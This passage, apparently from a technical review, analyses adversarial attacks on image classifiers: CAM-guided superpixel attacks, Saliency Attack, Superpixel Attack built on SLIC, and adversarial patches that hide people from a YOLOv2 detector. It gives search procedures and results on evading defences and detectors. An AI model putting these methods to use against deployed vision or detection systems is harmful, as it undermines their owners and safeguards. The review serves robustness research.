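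### Finding the salient area with a class activation map

Dong and colleagues decide which pixels may change using a class activation map (CAM), a heat map of the parts of an image that count towards a particular class. A CAM relies on final steps that many convolutional networks share. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each with high values wherever some pattern occurs in the image. The network averages each feature map over all positions (global average pooling) and computes a raw score for each class as a weighted sum of these averages.

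A CAM applies the same weights before the averaging. *CIS-Net* (2019), which uses such maps to study a network that detects hidden data, computes them from the feature maps and the class weights. With Aₖ(u, v) for the value of the k-th feature map at position (u, v), and w for the weight that connects this feature map to class c, the map is

CAM_c(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ,c · Aₖ(u, v).

The average of the class activation map over all positions equals the class's raw score, apart from a constant, so the map's value at each position is that position's contribution. For example, a network might have two feature maps, one for round crusts and one for wood grain, with weights of 2 and −0.5 for "bagel". A position on the bagel with activations of 3 and 0 would then contribute 6 to the score, and a position on the table with activations of 0 and 2 would contribute −1.

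Inception-v3 already ends in global average pooling. For networks that do not, *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes replacing the last fully connected layer with this pooling. The maps are coarse. Inception-v3's maps have 8 × 8 positions, so each value covers an area about 37 pixels wide in a 299 × 299 image. Dong and colleagues turn the map into a mask of zeros and ones, and the attack may change only the pixels marked 1.

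Dong and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the background unchanged. When they split the noise into a foreground and a background part of equal size, the foreground part did more to mislead the classifier. The main object also tends to have more texture than its surroundings, and texture hides noise from a detector. The second reason holds only on average, since a plain white mug on a gravel path has less texture than the path.

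A score-based attacker cannot compute the class activation map, because it sees only the confidence scores and not the feature maps or class weights. It could compute a map from a surrogate model, but the surrogate may respond to different parts of the image than the target model does. Ho and colleagues note that CAM-based attacks need internal activations, while their own attack does not.

### What the constraints cost

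On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues compared their attack with the same gradient methods without the constraints. FGM takes one step, I-FGM takes many small ones, and MI-FGM adds momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The constrained versions are SA-FGM, SAI-FGM and M-SAI-FGM, where SA stands for "superpixel-guided attentional".

With a single step, the unconstrained attack succeeded more often, as the linear approximation predicts, because in the constrained attack derivatives of opposite sign cancel within a superpixel and those in the background are ignored. With many steps, both versions succeeded on nearly 100% of images when they attacked the model directly. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the constrained attack keeps its strength, but success rates this high cannot show how much weaker one attack is than the other. A better test would limit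 the perturbation more tightly, so that both attacks sometimes failed.

The constrained attacks did better than the unconstrained ones in most of the black-box tests. These tests presumably used transfer attacks, since the method needs gradients. If so, the result agrees with Dabouei's finding that smooth perturbations transfer better, and the constraints may help an attacker who has to rely on a surrogate model.

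Ho and colleagues later listed M-SAI-FGM with a success rate of 67.4% in a table of untargeted superpixel attacks on Inception-v3. They do not state whether they ran the attack themselves or reused an earlier result, or whether it used gradients from Inception-v3 or from a surrogate. A transfer attack is the more likely explanation for the lower figure, because the attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time when it uses the target model's own gradients, but a much tighter limit on the perturbation could also explain it.

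### Survival under processing and detection

For the tests with image processing, Dong and colleagues chose 2,000 ImageNet images that the classifier still got right after processing, so any error on the attacked versions was due to the attack and not to the processing alone. They used perturbation sizes of 4, 8 and 16, or about 0.016, 0.031 and 0.063 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The clearest result is for pooling, a defence that replaces the pixels under a small window with their average or maximum. With a window width of 5 and a perturbation size of 16, SAI-FGM still succeeded on 79.82% of images, compared with 30.38% for I-FGM. Someone who tested pooling only against I-FGM would conclude that it stops about 70% of attacks and miss that SAI-FGM usually succeeds at the same nominal perturbation size.

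Dong and colleagues also shrank the attacked images by factors of up to 3 and then enlarged them. The superpixel versions again had the higher success rate, in this case at every perturbation size. JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail, which includes much of the noise from a pixel-wise attack. At a quality setting of 95, I-FGM and SAI-FGM both still succeeded on most images. As the quality fell, I-FGM quickly lost its effect, while SAI-FGM stayed effective much longer. Below a setting of 25, both became much weaker, but SAI-FGM still succeeded more often.

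In these tests the attacker has the model but does not know how the defender processes the input. An attacker who did know could include the processing when computing the gradient, so an attack against pooling could exceed even 79.82%.

SAI-FGM also escaped steganalysis much more often than I-FGM at every perturbation size, and merging similar neighbouring superpixels lowered the detection rate further. This fits the argument about boundaries. Two adjacent superpixels of nearly the same colour have no strong edge between them, so a jump in the noise there would be conspicuous, and merging removes it. However, the advantage may depend on how the detector was trained. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* proposes a separate detector for each well-known attack, and a detector trained on superpixel noise could use the noise at the boundaries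 to detect the attack.

### How many superpixels?

Splitting superpixels into smaller ones keeps every perturbation the attacker could already make and can add new ones. With one pixel per superpixel, the smoothness constraint disappears. But smaller superpixels have a larger share of their pixels near a boundary, where blurring mixes different changes.

In a square region 30 pixels wide, 75% of the pixels have a 5 × 5 window that stays inside the region. The share falls to 36% at a width of 10 pixels and to 4% at 5 pixels. On a 299 × 299 image, these widths correspond to about 100, 900 and 3,600 regions, respectively.

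Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, describe the same trade-off, in which more superpixels make an attack more effective but less robust. They offer this as an intuition rather than a measured result, citing Dong and colleagues among others. They study the adversarial patch, a conspicuous pattern that a person wears or carries to avoid detection by a camera system. The patch's distance from the camera varies, and when the patch appears smaller, neighbouring colours blend, much as they do under pooling.

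Bagley and colleagues therefore group the pixels of the patch itself with SLIC and give each group a single colour. They train the patch on photographs of people against YOLOv2, an object detector they have full access to. In each round they cluster the patch, randomly vary its rotation, size, brightness and contrast, add noise, and paste it onto the people in the photographs. They then adjust the patch to lower the detector's highest confidence that any object is present, with a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

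Earlier attacks ran SLIC once and kept the boundaries fixed. Here the boundaries move as the patch changes, so the attack requires derivatives through the clustering step. Bagley and colleagues compute them by temporarily holding each pixel's membership fixed and using the implicit function theorem, which gives how fast an equation's solution changes with its inputs. In the simplest case, a group's colour is the average of its pixels, so raising one pixel's value in a group of 50 raises the group's colour by a fiftieth as much. The next clustering can then assign pixels to different groups.

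The clustered patches outperformed earlier designs in both digital and physical tests. For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen with life-sized cardboard figures, which let them test every design at the same positions, distances and angles.

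## Saliency Attack: searching only where the main object is

Dong and colleagues located the main object with a class activation map, which requires access to the network's internals. A score-based attacker can instead get a mask of the object from a separate program that outlines it in the photograph. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses such masks to make black-box attacks harder to see. Parsimonious Attack and Square Attack save queries by covering the whole picture with noise, which a person or an automatic detector can easily notice. Saliency Attack starts from the clean image, adds noise to small parts of the main object, and stops as soon as the classifier errs.

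Saliency Attack's regions are square blocks cut off at the edge of the mask, not superpixels, so a block on a dog's neck may contain both fur and collar. Some later work nevertheless groups it with superpixel attacks. Oe and colleagues instead list it with attacks that reduce the number of changed pixels, and they knew of no earlier black-box attack that used superpixels.

### A mask that costs no queries

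An attacker with full access to a network can compute how strongly its output depends on each pixel and display the result as a saliency map. JSMA, an early gradient-based attack, uses such a map to pick the pixels it changes. Dai and colleagues observed that the bright pixels in these maps lie roughly where the main object is, so they replaced the map with a mask from a salient-object detector, a network that finds whatever stands out in a picture. The detector needs only the image, so making the mask requires no queries to the classifier under attack.

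Dai and colleagues use a detector, PFA, that gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, and the attack may change only pixels that score at least 0.1. This threshold is low, so the mask of allowed pixels is large. When they confined Parsimonious Attack to the mask, the noise covered an average of 35.5% of the image.

The choice of detector makes little difference. In the doctoral thesis *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*, Dai (2026) compared PFA with another detector, TRACER, at five thresholds between 0.025 and 0.3. The success rate on Inception-v3 stayed between 89.6% and 93.9%.

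However, the mask depends only on the image, not on the class the attacker wants to suppress. If a photo classified as "bagel" shows a person holding one, the detector may outline the person and leave out the bagel.

### Ranking blocks and refining the best

Parsimonious Attack changes every pixel value by +ε or −ε. Saliency Attack also allows a value to stay unchanged, and all values start that way. With the default settings, the search works as follows.

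1. Divide the image, resized to 256 × 256 pixels, into blocks of 16 × 16 and discard everything outside the mask.
2. For each block, query the image once with the block raised by ε and once with it lowered by ε. Record the better sign and its score.
3. Rank the blocks by how far they lower the margin loss. Add the noise for the top block if it improves on the best result so far.
4. Split this block into four and try flipping the sign of the noise in each part, with one query per part. Keep the best flip if it helps, then split that part again, down to single pixels if necessary.
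5. When no smaller part helps, go back up a level and try the next block in the ranking.
6. If the classifier is still right at the end, start again with blocks half as wide.

The image is divided into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 blocks, so the first ranking takes up to 512 queries. Blocks wholly outside the mask need no queries. If the mask covers 35.5% of the image, its area equals about 91 blocks, and the ranking takes roughly 180 queries, plus some for blocks that the mask's edge cuts through. Even that is a slow start compared with Square Attack, which had a median of 24 queries on the same network.

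Each split takes four queries, so following one block down to a single pixel takes 16. Later rounds need more queries because they begin with a new ranking. Without a mask, ranking the 8 × 8 blocks would take 2,048 queries, and ranking the 4 × 4 blocks would take 8,192.

Flipping signs recovers some of the effect that cancels out within a block. Suppose the derivatives of the margin loss sum to −6, −2, 1 and 2 in the block's four quarters. Raising the whole block by 0.05 changes the loss by about 0.05 × (−5) = −0.25. Raising the first two quarters by 0.05 and lowering the other two by the same amount changes it by about 0.05 × (−11) = −0.55. The flips make each block more effective, so the attack needs fewer blocks, although flipped pixels still count as changed.

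A literal implementation of the published pseudocode would not reproduce the reported perturbations. The pseudocode compares each block's score from the ranking with the best score so far, so once the top block has been accepted, no lower-ranked block can pass the test. Each round would then add noise to at most one starting block, for a total of at most 340 pixels, or 0.5% of the image, over all rounds. The reported perturbations cover 3% to 4%, so the actual program presumably rescores each further block together with the noise already added.

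Dai and colleagues compute the margin from the network's raw class scores, before the network converts them into confidences. An attacker who sees only the confidences can compute the same margin, because the difference between two raw scores equals the difference between the logarithms of the corresponding confidences.

### How visible is the noise?

Norms are an imperfect measure of how visible a change is because they don't depend on where in the image it lies. Dai and colleagues therefore use most apparent distortion (MAD). Larson and Chandler (2010) designed this measure in *Most apparent distortion* to predict how people rate damaged images, such as heavily compressed photographs. MAD compares the altered image with the original. A score of 0 means no visible difference, and scores have no upper limit.

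Larson and Chandler argue that people judge slight and severe damage differently. When the damage is slight, viewers search for flaws. The first part of MAD, d_detect, therefore counts an error only where it has enough contrast to stand out from the picture around it, so noise in dense foliage counts for less than the same noise in a clear sky. When the damage is obvious, viewers instead try to make out the subject. The second part, d_appear, compares the texture of the two images at five scales and four orientations, with most weight on coarse patterns. The two parts combine as

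MAD = d_detect^α · d_appear^(1−α), with α = 1 / (1 + 0.467 · d_detect^0.130).

The weight α falls from 0.68 when d_detect is 1 to 0.54 when it is 100, so appearance gradually counts for more as the damage grows. Larson and Chandler chose the two constants to fit one set of human ratings.

The evidence for using MAD on adversarial images comes from *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019). In that study, 18 people compared 360 adversarial images with the originals and rated the difference on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". MAD had a correlation of 0.977 with the average ratings, compared with 0.914 for L2, 0.885 for L0 and only 0.517 for L∞, the norm that Square Attack and Saliency Attack both limit.

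But MAD's accuracy may not carry over to region-based attacks. Fezza and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, on 12 photographs, and these do not leave the solid blocks of noise typical of region-based attacks. *SCOOTER* (2025), a human study of attacks with no norm limit, found that no existing measure that compares an image with its original could reliably replace human judgement.

Dai and colleagues treat a perturbation as imperceptible if its MAD is at most 30. They chose this threshold by eye, from pictures with MAD scores between 10 and 50, and did not test it on viewers. The pictures came from Boundary Attack, a label-only attack whose noise looks different from block-shaped perturbations.

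### Success with and without the visibility threshold

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 10,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and budgets of 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 queries. They also ran Parsimonious Attack and Square Attack confined to the same masks, and TVDBA, whose loss includes a measure of image similarity. The table shows the results for 30,000 queries.

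| Attack | Success rate | Success with MAD ≤ 30 | L2 | L0 (share of image) | Average MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious Attack | 99.8% | 14.8% | 22.17 | 100.0% | 53.1 |
| Parsimonious Attack, masked | 99.2% | 12.9% | 13.45 | 35.5% | 45.3 |
| Square Attack | 99.8% | 3.1% | 25.33 | 99.0% | 56.2 |
| Square Attack, masked | 96.4% | 25.9% | 14.48 | 34.1% | 37.2 |
| TVDBA | 98.4% | 23.5% | 10.93 | 20.0% | 38.1 |
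| Saliency Attack | 94.8% | 87.5% | 3.81 | 4.0% | 13.0 |

Saliency Attack has the lowest success rate of the six attacks without the visibility threshold, but by far the highest with it. The same is true for the smaller query budgets. Saliency Attack's success rate was 84.3% with 3,000 queries and 92.4% with 10,000. Applying the threshold lowered these rates to 79.8% and 85.8%, while Square Attack never exceeded 3.1% with the threshold.

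The mask accounts for only a small part of this lead. Confining Square Attack to the main object raised its success rate under the threshold from 3.1% to 25.9%, but confining Parsimonious Attack slightly lowered its rate. Both still filled nearly the whole mask with noise. Saliency Attack changed about a ninth of that area because it starts from a clean image and adds one block at a time.

The exact threshold hardly affects the comparison with ordinary Square Attack, since the average scores of 13 and 56 are both far from 30. It matters more for TVDBA and masked Square Attack, which average just under 40. Dai and colleagues also plotted results for thresholds of 20 and 40, and Saliency Attack led at both for most query budgets.

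The L2 figures are not all on the same scale. Changing every value by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 22.17 on a 256 × 256 colour image and 25.9 on a 299 × 299 one, so Dai and colleagues evidently measured Parsimonious Attack's noise at the smaller size and Square Attack's at the larger. If Saliency Attack's 3.81 was also measured at the smaller size, it corresponds to about 4.45 at the larger, which is still less than a fifth of Square Attack's norm.

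A more serious limitation is that every attack ran at a limit of 0.05, although lowering the limit also makes Square Attack less visible. At 4/255, where Andriushchenko and colleagues found its noise imperceptible in their examples, Square Attack succeeded on 94.6% of images with up to 10,000 queries, compared with 92.4% for Saliency Attack at 0.05. It also needed only about half as many queries as Saliency Attack, which averaged 1,947 according to Dai's thesis. Without MAD scores for Square Attack at 4/255, it remains unclear whether strong noise on 4% of a picture is harder to see than noise a third as strong over the whole picture.

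At 0.05, Square Attack averaged only 222 queries. To combine query count and visibility in one measure, the 2023 journal version of *Saliency Attack* and the thesis report "effective queries", which the thesis defines as the average number of queries divided by the success rate under the MAD threshold. The values are 2,282 for Saliency Attack, 2,526 for masked Square Attack and 9,250 for ordinary Square Attack. These averages leave out failures. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the three attacks use about 3,000, 4,200 and 10,900 queries per imperceptible success, respectively, so Saliency Attack's lead over masked Square Attack is larger than in the published figures.

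The advantage also depends on the target model. On ResNet-50, Dai reports that Saliency Attack had a success rate of 97.2% with 10,000 queries. With the MAD threshold, the rate fell to 67.3%, compared with 85.8% on Inception-v3. The noise covered 5.4% of the image, up from 3.4% on Inception-v3, and the average MAD was nearly twice as high, at 24.5. Square Attack succeeded on all images without the threshold, but on only 1.6% with it.

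The two publications also count success differently for Boundary Attack. The 2022 paper gives it a success rate of 100%, because the attack starts from images that are already misclassified. The thesis counts an image as a failure if its noise is still above the L∞ limit when the budget runs out, and reports a success rate of 2.1%.

### What the mask contributes

To separate the effect of the mask from that of the search, Dai and colleagues ran the same search inside the mask, on the whole image, and only outside the mask. They used 1,000 images and Inception-v3.

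| Where the attack may add noise | Average queries | Success rate | Success with MAD ≤ 30 | L2 | L0 (share of image) | Average MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the mask | 1,958 | 93.6% | 86.2% | 3.71 | 3.8% | 12.9 |
| Whole image | 2,563 | 95.5% | 79.6% | 3.84 | 4.2% | 16.4 |
| Outside the mask | 3,128 | 78.2% | 57.0% | 4.94 | 6.5% | 21.6 |

Searching only within the mask used 24% fewer queries than searching the whole image, but its success rate was 1.9 percentage points lower. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the averages are about 2,470 with the mask and 2,900 without it, which reduces the saving to 15%.

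Searching a smaller area would save queries wherever that area was in the image. The first ranking takes 512 queries for the whole image and roughly 180 for a mask of typical size. This difference of about 330 queries is more than half of the 605-query gap between the two averages. Dai and colleagues did not test a random region of the same area, which would have shown how much the location adds.

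The results outside the mask are better evidence that location matters. The background is nearly twice as large as the masked area, so the attack had more pixels to choose from, yet its success rate was 15 percentage points lower there. Restricting an attack to the main object is therefore useful but not necessary, since noise in the background alone still caused an error on 78.2% of images.

In the examples that Dai and colleagues show, searching the whole image produced almost the same perturbations as searching inside the mask, because the ranking found the sensitive blocks without the mask. Knowing where the object is saves the attacker some queries, but the attacker can also find the sensitive regions by querying the classifier, as later attacks do. SPARC hides regions to find out which ones matter, and Wang (2026), in *SeRI*, identifies sensitive regions for label-only attacks without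 using gradients.

The mask does more to make the noise less visible. Removing the mask left the noise nearly the same size by L2 and L0 but raised the average MAD by 27%. Dong and colleagues had argued that the main object's texture hides noise from a detector, and Zhou (2022) makes the same argument about human viewers in *Object-Attentional Untargeted Adversarial Attack*.

The search method matters more than the mask. A simpler greedy search inside the same mask succeeded on only 56.0% of images with its best block size, 32 × 32 pixels. With 16 × 16 blocks, its noise was extremely small (average MAD 4.8), but it averaged 4,039 queries and succeeded on 35.4% of images. The full method's success rate peaked with a starting block size of 16 × 16, because larger blocks are too coarse and the first ranking of smaller ones uses too much of the query budget.

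### Two tests against detectors

Dai and colleagues also tested whether two detectors could recognise the attacked images. The first, Feature Squeezing, reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image, then compares the classifier's outputs before and after. A large difference suggests an attack. The second is a neural network originally built to find hidden data in images. They trained it further on clean images and on adversarial images from seven attacks, with 1,000 from each.

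Feature Squeezing detected 21.2% of the images from Saliency Attack, compared with 26.1% for masked Square Attack, 33.3% for Parsimonious Attack and 47.8% for ordinary Square Attack. Saliency Attack's low rate is somewhat surprising, since smoothing should remove small patches of noise more easily than large ones.

The trained network detected 50.4% of the images from Saliency Attack, 63.1% from masked Square Attack, 85.4% from Square Attack and 89.7% from Parsimonious Attack. Dai and colleagues interpret 50.4% as no better than guessing. That is true only if the network also flags about half of all clean images, and they do not report its false positive rate. If it flagged only 5% of clean images, detecting half of the attacks would be far better than guessing.

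Neither detector was trained only on Saliency Attack. Just a seventh of the adversarial training images came from it, and several of the other attacks covered the whole picture with noise, which may have made the detectors sensitive to different patterns. A detector trained on this attack alone could learn to detect the edges of its blocks. At a limit of ε = 0.05, noise that stops at the edge of a block creates a jump of about 13 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, and a change from +ε to −ε creates one of about 25. On smooth fur or a plain sleeve, such a detector should easily pick up jumps that follow a regular grid.

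Dai and colleagues left testing on adversarially trained models for future work. These models are a harder test for an attack that changes only 4% of the image, because they resist even noise that covers the whole image.

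## Superpixel Attack: flipping the noise one superpixel at a time

Superpixel Attack, which Oe and colleagues designed for an L∞ limit, covers the whole picture with noise. Like Parsimonious Attack and Square Attack, it moves every pixel value up or down by ε. The search then revises the signs of these changes one superpixel at a time, so the shape of each region depends on the photograph. Saliency Attack instead uses the photograph to decide where noise may go, and adds the noise in square blocks.

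### How SLIC draws the regions

The superpixels come from SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which Achanta, Shaji and colleagues introduced in 2010 in *SLIC Superpixels*. SLIC adapts k-means, a standard method for sorting points into groups. It treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for its position and three for its colour in CIELAB, a colour space in which equal small distances look like roughly equal colour differences to people. SLIC divides an image of N pixels into K superpixels as follows.

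1. Place K centres on a regular grid with a spacing of S = √(N/K) pixels. Move each centre to the spot in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood where the colours change least, so that it does not start on an edge.
2. Assign each pixel to the nearest centre, considering only centres whose surrounding window of 2S × 2S pixels contains it.
3. Move each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels.
4. Repeat the last two steps, usually ten times in all.
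5. Give any stray pixels that are cut off from the rest of their group to a neighbouring superpixel.

"Nearest" refers to a distance that combines colour and position:

D = d_colour + (m/S) · d_space.

Oe and colleagues write the weight m as α. Suppose SLIC divides a 299 × 299 photograph of the bagel into 64 superpixels, so that the centres are about 37 pixels apart. A pixel at the edge of the crust is 15 pixels from a centre on the tabletop and 25 pixels from a centre on the crust. Its colour distance is 20 from the tabletop centre and 4 from the crust centre. With m = 10, D is 20 + 4.0 = 24.0 for the tabletop and 4 + 6.7 = 10.7 for the crust, so the pixel joins the crust. With m = 1,000, the distances are about 421 and 672, so the pixel joins the tabletop, whose centre is closer. When this happens all over the image, the superpixels become squares.

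Dividing by S keeps the balance between colour and position similar for superpixels of any size. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) point out in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* that without this division, position would dominate in large superpixels and colour in small ones. This matters for Superpixel Attack because its superpixels range from about 150 pixels wide, when it uses 4, to about 19 pixels wide, when it uses 256.

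Oe and colleagues' printed formula leaves out the division. Taken literally, with distances in pixels, it gives 170 for the tabletop and 254 for the crust even at α = 10, so rebuilding the attack from it would produce regions close to squares. The omission is probably only in the notation, because they name the scikit-image library for this step, and its SLIC function is based on the published method. According to scikit-image's *skimage.segmentation* documentation, the best weight depends strongly on the image's contrast, and values from 0.01 to 100 are worth trying. With a fixed weight, a foggy photograph will have squarer superpixels than a sharp one because its colour distances are smaller.

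SLIC follows visible edges fairly well. Achanta and colleagues tested it on 300 photographs in which people had outlined the objects. With about 500 superpixels per image, 82% of the outlines lay within two pixels of a superpixel boundary. Superpixel Attack mostly uses larger superpixels, which cannot follow outlines as closely because the image then contains fewer boundaries.

SLIC is also fast. Achanta and colleagues measured 0.36 seconds for a 320 × 240 image on an ordinary processor of the time. Oe and colleagues found that SLIC took less time than running the classifier and accounted for very little of the total time in an attack with 1,000 queries.

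### One flip, one query

Oe and colleagues call their search method "versatile search". It begins with a uniform change to the whole image and refines it.

1. Raise every pixel value by ε and query the image.
2. Divide the image into 4 superpixels with SLIC.
3. Flip the sign of the noise in one superpixel and one colour channel, and query the result. Keep the flip if the loss is no worse for the attacker, and undo it otherwise.
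4. After trying every superpixel in all three channels, divide the image into 16 superpixels and go through them in the same way. Continue with 64, then 256.

A flip from +ε to −ε moves every value in the region by 2ε. In the linear approximation, it changes the margin loss by

−2ε · Σ gᵢ, with the sum over the region's values in that channel.

If the derivatives add up to 3 and ε is 4/255, the flip lowers M by about 0.094, twice as much as lowering the same values from the clean image would. So each query tests a fairly large change.

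If M were exactly linear, the effect of a flip would not depend on the signs elsewhere, so one pass through a level would find the best sign for every region. Ranking the regions first, as Parsimonious Attack does with its blocks, would then gain nothing. Superpixel Attack can act on each query result immediately, while Parsimonious Attack uses up to 64 queries to measure blocks before it makes its first choice. Real networks are not linear, so a flip that helped early on may later do harm, but the attack can reverse it at the next level.

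As in Parsimonious Attack, finer levels also recover effects that cancelled out within larger regions. But SLIC runs from scratch at each level, with more centres, so the new superpixels need not fit inside the old ones. A boundary misplaced at 16 superpixels may therefore disappear at 64, whereas Parsimonious Attack keeps the edges of its first blocks throughout because it divides each block into smaller ones.

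### How far a budget reaches

Each superpixel takes three trials, one per colour channel, and each trial uses one query. If SLIC returns exactly as many superpixels as requested, the number of queries at each level is fixed in advance.

| Superpixels | Queries for this level | Total queries | Typical width on a 299 × 299 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (every value raised) | 1 | 1 | Whole image |
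| 4 | 12 | 13 | 150 pixels |
| 16 | 48 | 61 | 75 pixels |
| 64 | 192 | 253 | 37 pixels |
| 256 | 768 | 1,021 | 19 pixels |

With 100 queries, the attack gets about a fifth of the way through the level with 64 superpixels. With 500, it gets about a third of the way through the level with 256, and with 1,000 it stops 21 trials short of finishing that level. The next level, with 1,024 superpixels, would need 3,072 more queries, so an attack limited to 1,000 queries never tries regions that small.

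These totals are approximate because scikit-image treats the requested number of superpixels as a target and, by default, removes pieces smaller than half the expected size. If it returned 240 superpixels instead of 256, the fourth level would take 720 queries, and the attack would finish that level after 973 queries in total.

After the first few dozen queries, the regions in Superpixel Attack are about as large as those in Square Attack. Between steps 50 and 200, the superpixels are about 37 pixels wide for most of the period, compared with 33 pixels for the squares in Square Attack's original schedule. From then until step 1,000, the superpixels are mostly about 19 pixels wide and the squares are 24. It would therefore be hard to explain a large difference between the two attacks at 1,000 queries by region size alone.

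### Squares against superpixels

Oe and colleagues tested which region shapes work best by measuring two properties of the regions along with the attack's success rate. Colour variance is low if all the pixels in a region have nearly the same colour. Compactness is high if the region is rounded or square, and low if it is long or ragged. A common measure of compactness compares a region's area A with its perimeter P:

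4πA / P².

A circle scores 1 and a square scores 0.79. A rectangle scores 0.50 if it is four times as long as it is wide, and 0.17 if it is sixteen times as long as it is wide.

Grouping pixels of the same colour may help because they often belong to the same surface, and Ilyas and colleagues expected pixels with similar values to have similar derivatives. Compactness may help because the derivatives of nearby pixels are more likely to agree, and because a compact region contains more of the complete filter fields that Andriushchenko and colleagues used to argue for squares.

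But the two properties conflict. With a low α, SLIC follows colour closely and produces ragged shapes. Raising α makes the shapes more compact but mixes colours within them, until they become the plain squares at α = 1,000.

Oe and colleagues ran the attack with different regions, including these squares, on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with an L∞ limit of 4/255 and up to 500 iterations. The attack tended to succeed more often when regions had low colour variance and high compactness. They chose superpixels because these balance the two properties well, and concluded that fitting the regions to the image can raise the success rate.

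This is the fairest test of superpixels against squares in the literature on these attacks, because changing α changes only the shape of the regions. The starting noise, the rule for keeping a flip, the sequence of levels and the budget stay the same. Comparing Superpixel Attack with Square Attack does not isolate the effect of shape, because the two also differ in their starting noise, where they place the regions and how fast the regions shrink. Any of these differences could account for a gap of a few points.

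The test cannot show how much compactness and colour variance each contribute, because raising α increases both. The squares lie on a fixed grid, so the result may not hold for squares that can go anywhere. SLIC merges small fragments, so it may also return fewer regions when they are ragged, and the attack would then reach the next level sooner. Finally, the test used one fairly small, adversarially trained network, and an ordinary network may respond differently to region shape.

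The test also does not measure the derivatives themselves. CIELAB describes which colours look alike to people, but a classifier may not treat those colours alike. A more direct test would compute the gradient on a network the researcher has full access to and compare how much of it cancels within squares and within superpixels of the same size.

### Nineteen models

For the main comparison, Oe and colleagues attacked 19 ImageNet models with 5,000 images each. One was the standard ResNet-50 from the PyTorch library, and several research groups had trained the other 18 to resist attack. These 18 include older convolutional networks (ResNets), newer ones (ConvNeXt) and transformers such as XCiT and Swin. They compared Superpixel Attack with Parsimonious Attack, Square Attack, SignHunter and a later variant, Accelerated SignHunter.

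The table shows the success rates after 1,000 iterations for seven of the models. The group that trained each model is in brackets, and the last column gives the lead over the best rival in percentage points.

| Model | Parsimonious | Square | SignHunter | Superpixel | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch, ordinary) | 72.04% | 84.64% | 80.80% | 87.28% | 2.64 |
| ResNet-50 (Wong) | 56.62% | 56.62% | 52.46% | 59.96% | 3.34 |
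| ResNet-18 (Salman) | 58.60% | 58.72% | 54.92% | 61.98% | 3.26 |
| XCiT-S12 (Debenedetti) | 37.44% | 36.48% | 33.74% | 39.66% | 2.22 |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem (Singh) | 34.88% | 34.50% | 32.24% | 37.12% | 2.24 |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem (Singh) | 29.24% | 28.80% | 27.30% | 30.64% | 1.40 |
| Swin-L (Liu) | 28.18% | 27.44% | 25.86% | 29.90% | 1.72 |

Superpixel Attack had the highest success rate on all 19 models. Its average lead was 2.10 points over the next-best attack, or 105 of the 5,000 images, and 2.60 points over Square Attack. Parsimonious Attack was usually second. It beat Square Attack on 16 models and tied with it on one, although Square Attack did much better on the ordinary ResNet-50. The ranking of two attacks on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on adversarially trained ones.

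The lead averaged 2.9 points on the five adversarially trained ResNets, 1.7 on the six ConvNeXt models and 1.8 on the seven transformers. The similar figures for ConvNeXt and the transformers suggest that the benefit does not depend on convolutional filters. Among Singh's ConvNeXt models, the lead fell steadily as size increased, from 2.24 points on the smallest to 1.40 on the largest. Success rates fell too, so there may simply have been fewer images on which one attack could succeed and another fail.

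Superpixel Attack led by an average of 1.65 points after 100 iterations, but it was 2.52 points behind the best rival on the ordinary ResNet-50. SignHunter does well on this network in short runs and falls behind in longer ones. Superpixel Attack may start slowly here because it tests only large regions in the first 100 iterations, and an ordinary network may be more sensitive to finer patterns. Li and colleagues had suggested that defended models are less robust to noise that is uniform over regions, which would explain why large regions work better on those models.

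This one network also exaggerates how much the lead grows. Without it, the average lead grows only from about 1.9 points after 100 iterations to 2.1 after 1,000. On the adversarially trained models, Superpixel Attack therefore has most of its lead before it finishes the level with 64 superpixels. Regions 75 pixels wide can separate a large object from the sky but cannot follow most outlines, so part of the lead probably comes from the search method. For example, Parsimonious Attack may use most of its first 100 queries for its initial ranking.

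A larger budget helps little on the hardest models. On Swin-L, ten times as many iterations raised Superpixel Attack's success rate from 26.06% to 29.90%. Parsimonious Attack's rate rose from 24.16% to 28.18%, and Square Attack's from 23.36% to 27.44%.

### What the success rates count

The success rates on adversarially trained models are higher than they would be under the more usual definition, because Oe and colleagues count the model's mistakes on clean images as successes. Suppose a model misclassifies 40% of clean images and the reported success rate is 60%. The attack has then caused errors on only 20% of all images. The more usual definition leaves out the images misclassified from the start, so the rate would be 20 out of 60, or 33%.

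This shrinks the lead but does not change the ranking, because the same errors count for every attack. In the example, a lead of 2.1 points over all images becomes 3.5 points over the images that the model originally got right. To compare these rates with those from other papers, a reader needs each model's error rate on clean images.

Oe and colleagues used a single random seed, so we cannot tell from their figures how much the results vary from run to run. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overall lead. All the attacks ran on the same images, and if Superpixel Attack and a rival had different outcomes on 4% of them, the standard error of the gap between their success rates would be about 0.3 points. After 1,000 iterations, Superpixel Attack led on all 19 models, by 1.28 to 3.34 points. The models are not independent tests, since they share the images and many share a design,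 but a lucky seed would be unlikely to put the same attack ahead on every model. Small differences between models could be due to chance, so leads of 1.60 and 1.70 points on two XCiT models are not good evidence that superpixels work better on one than on the other.

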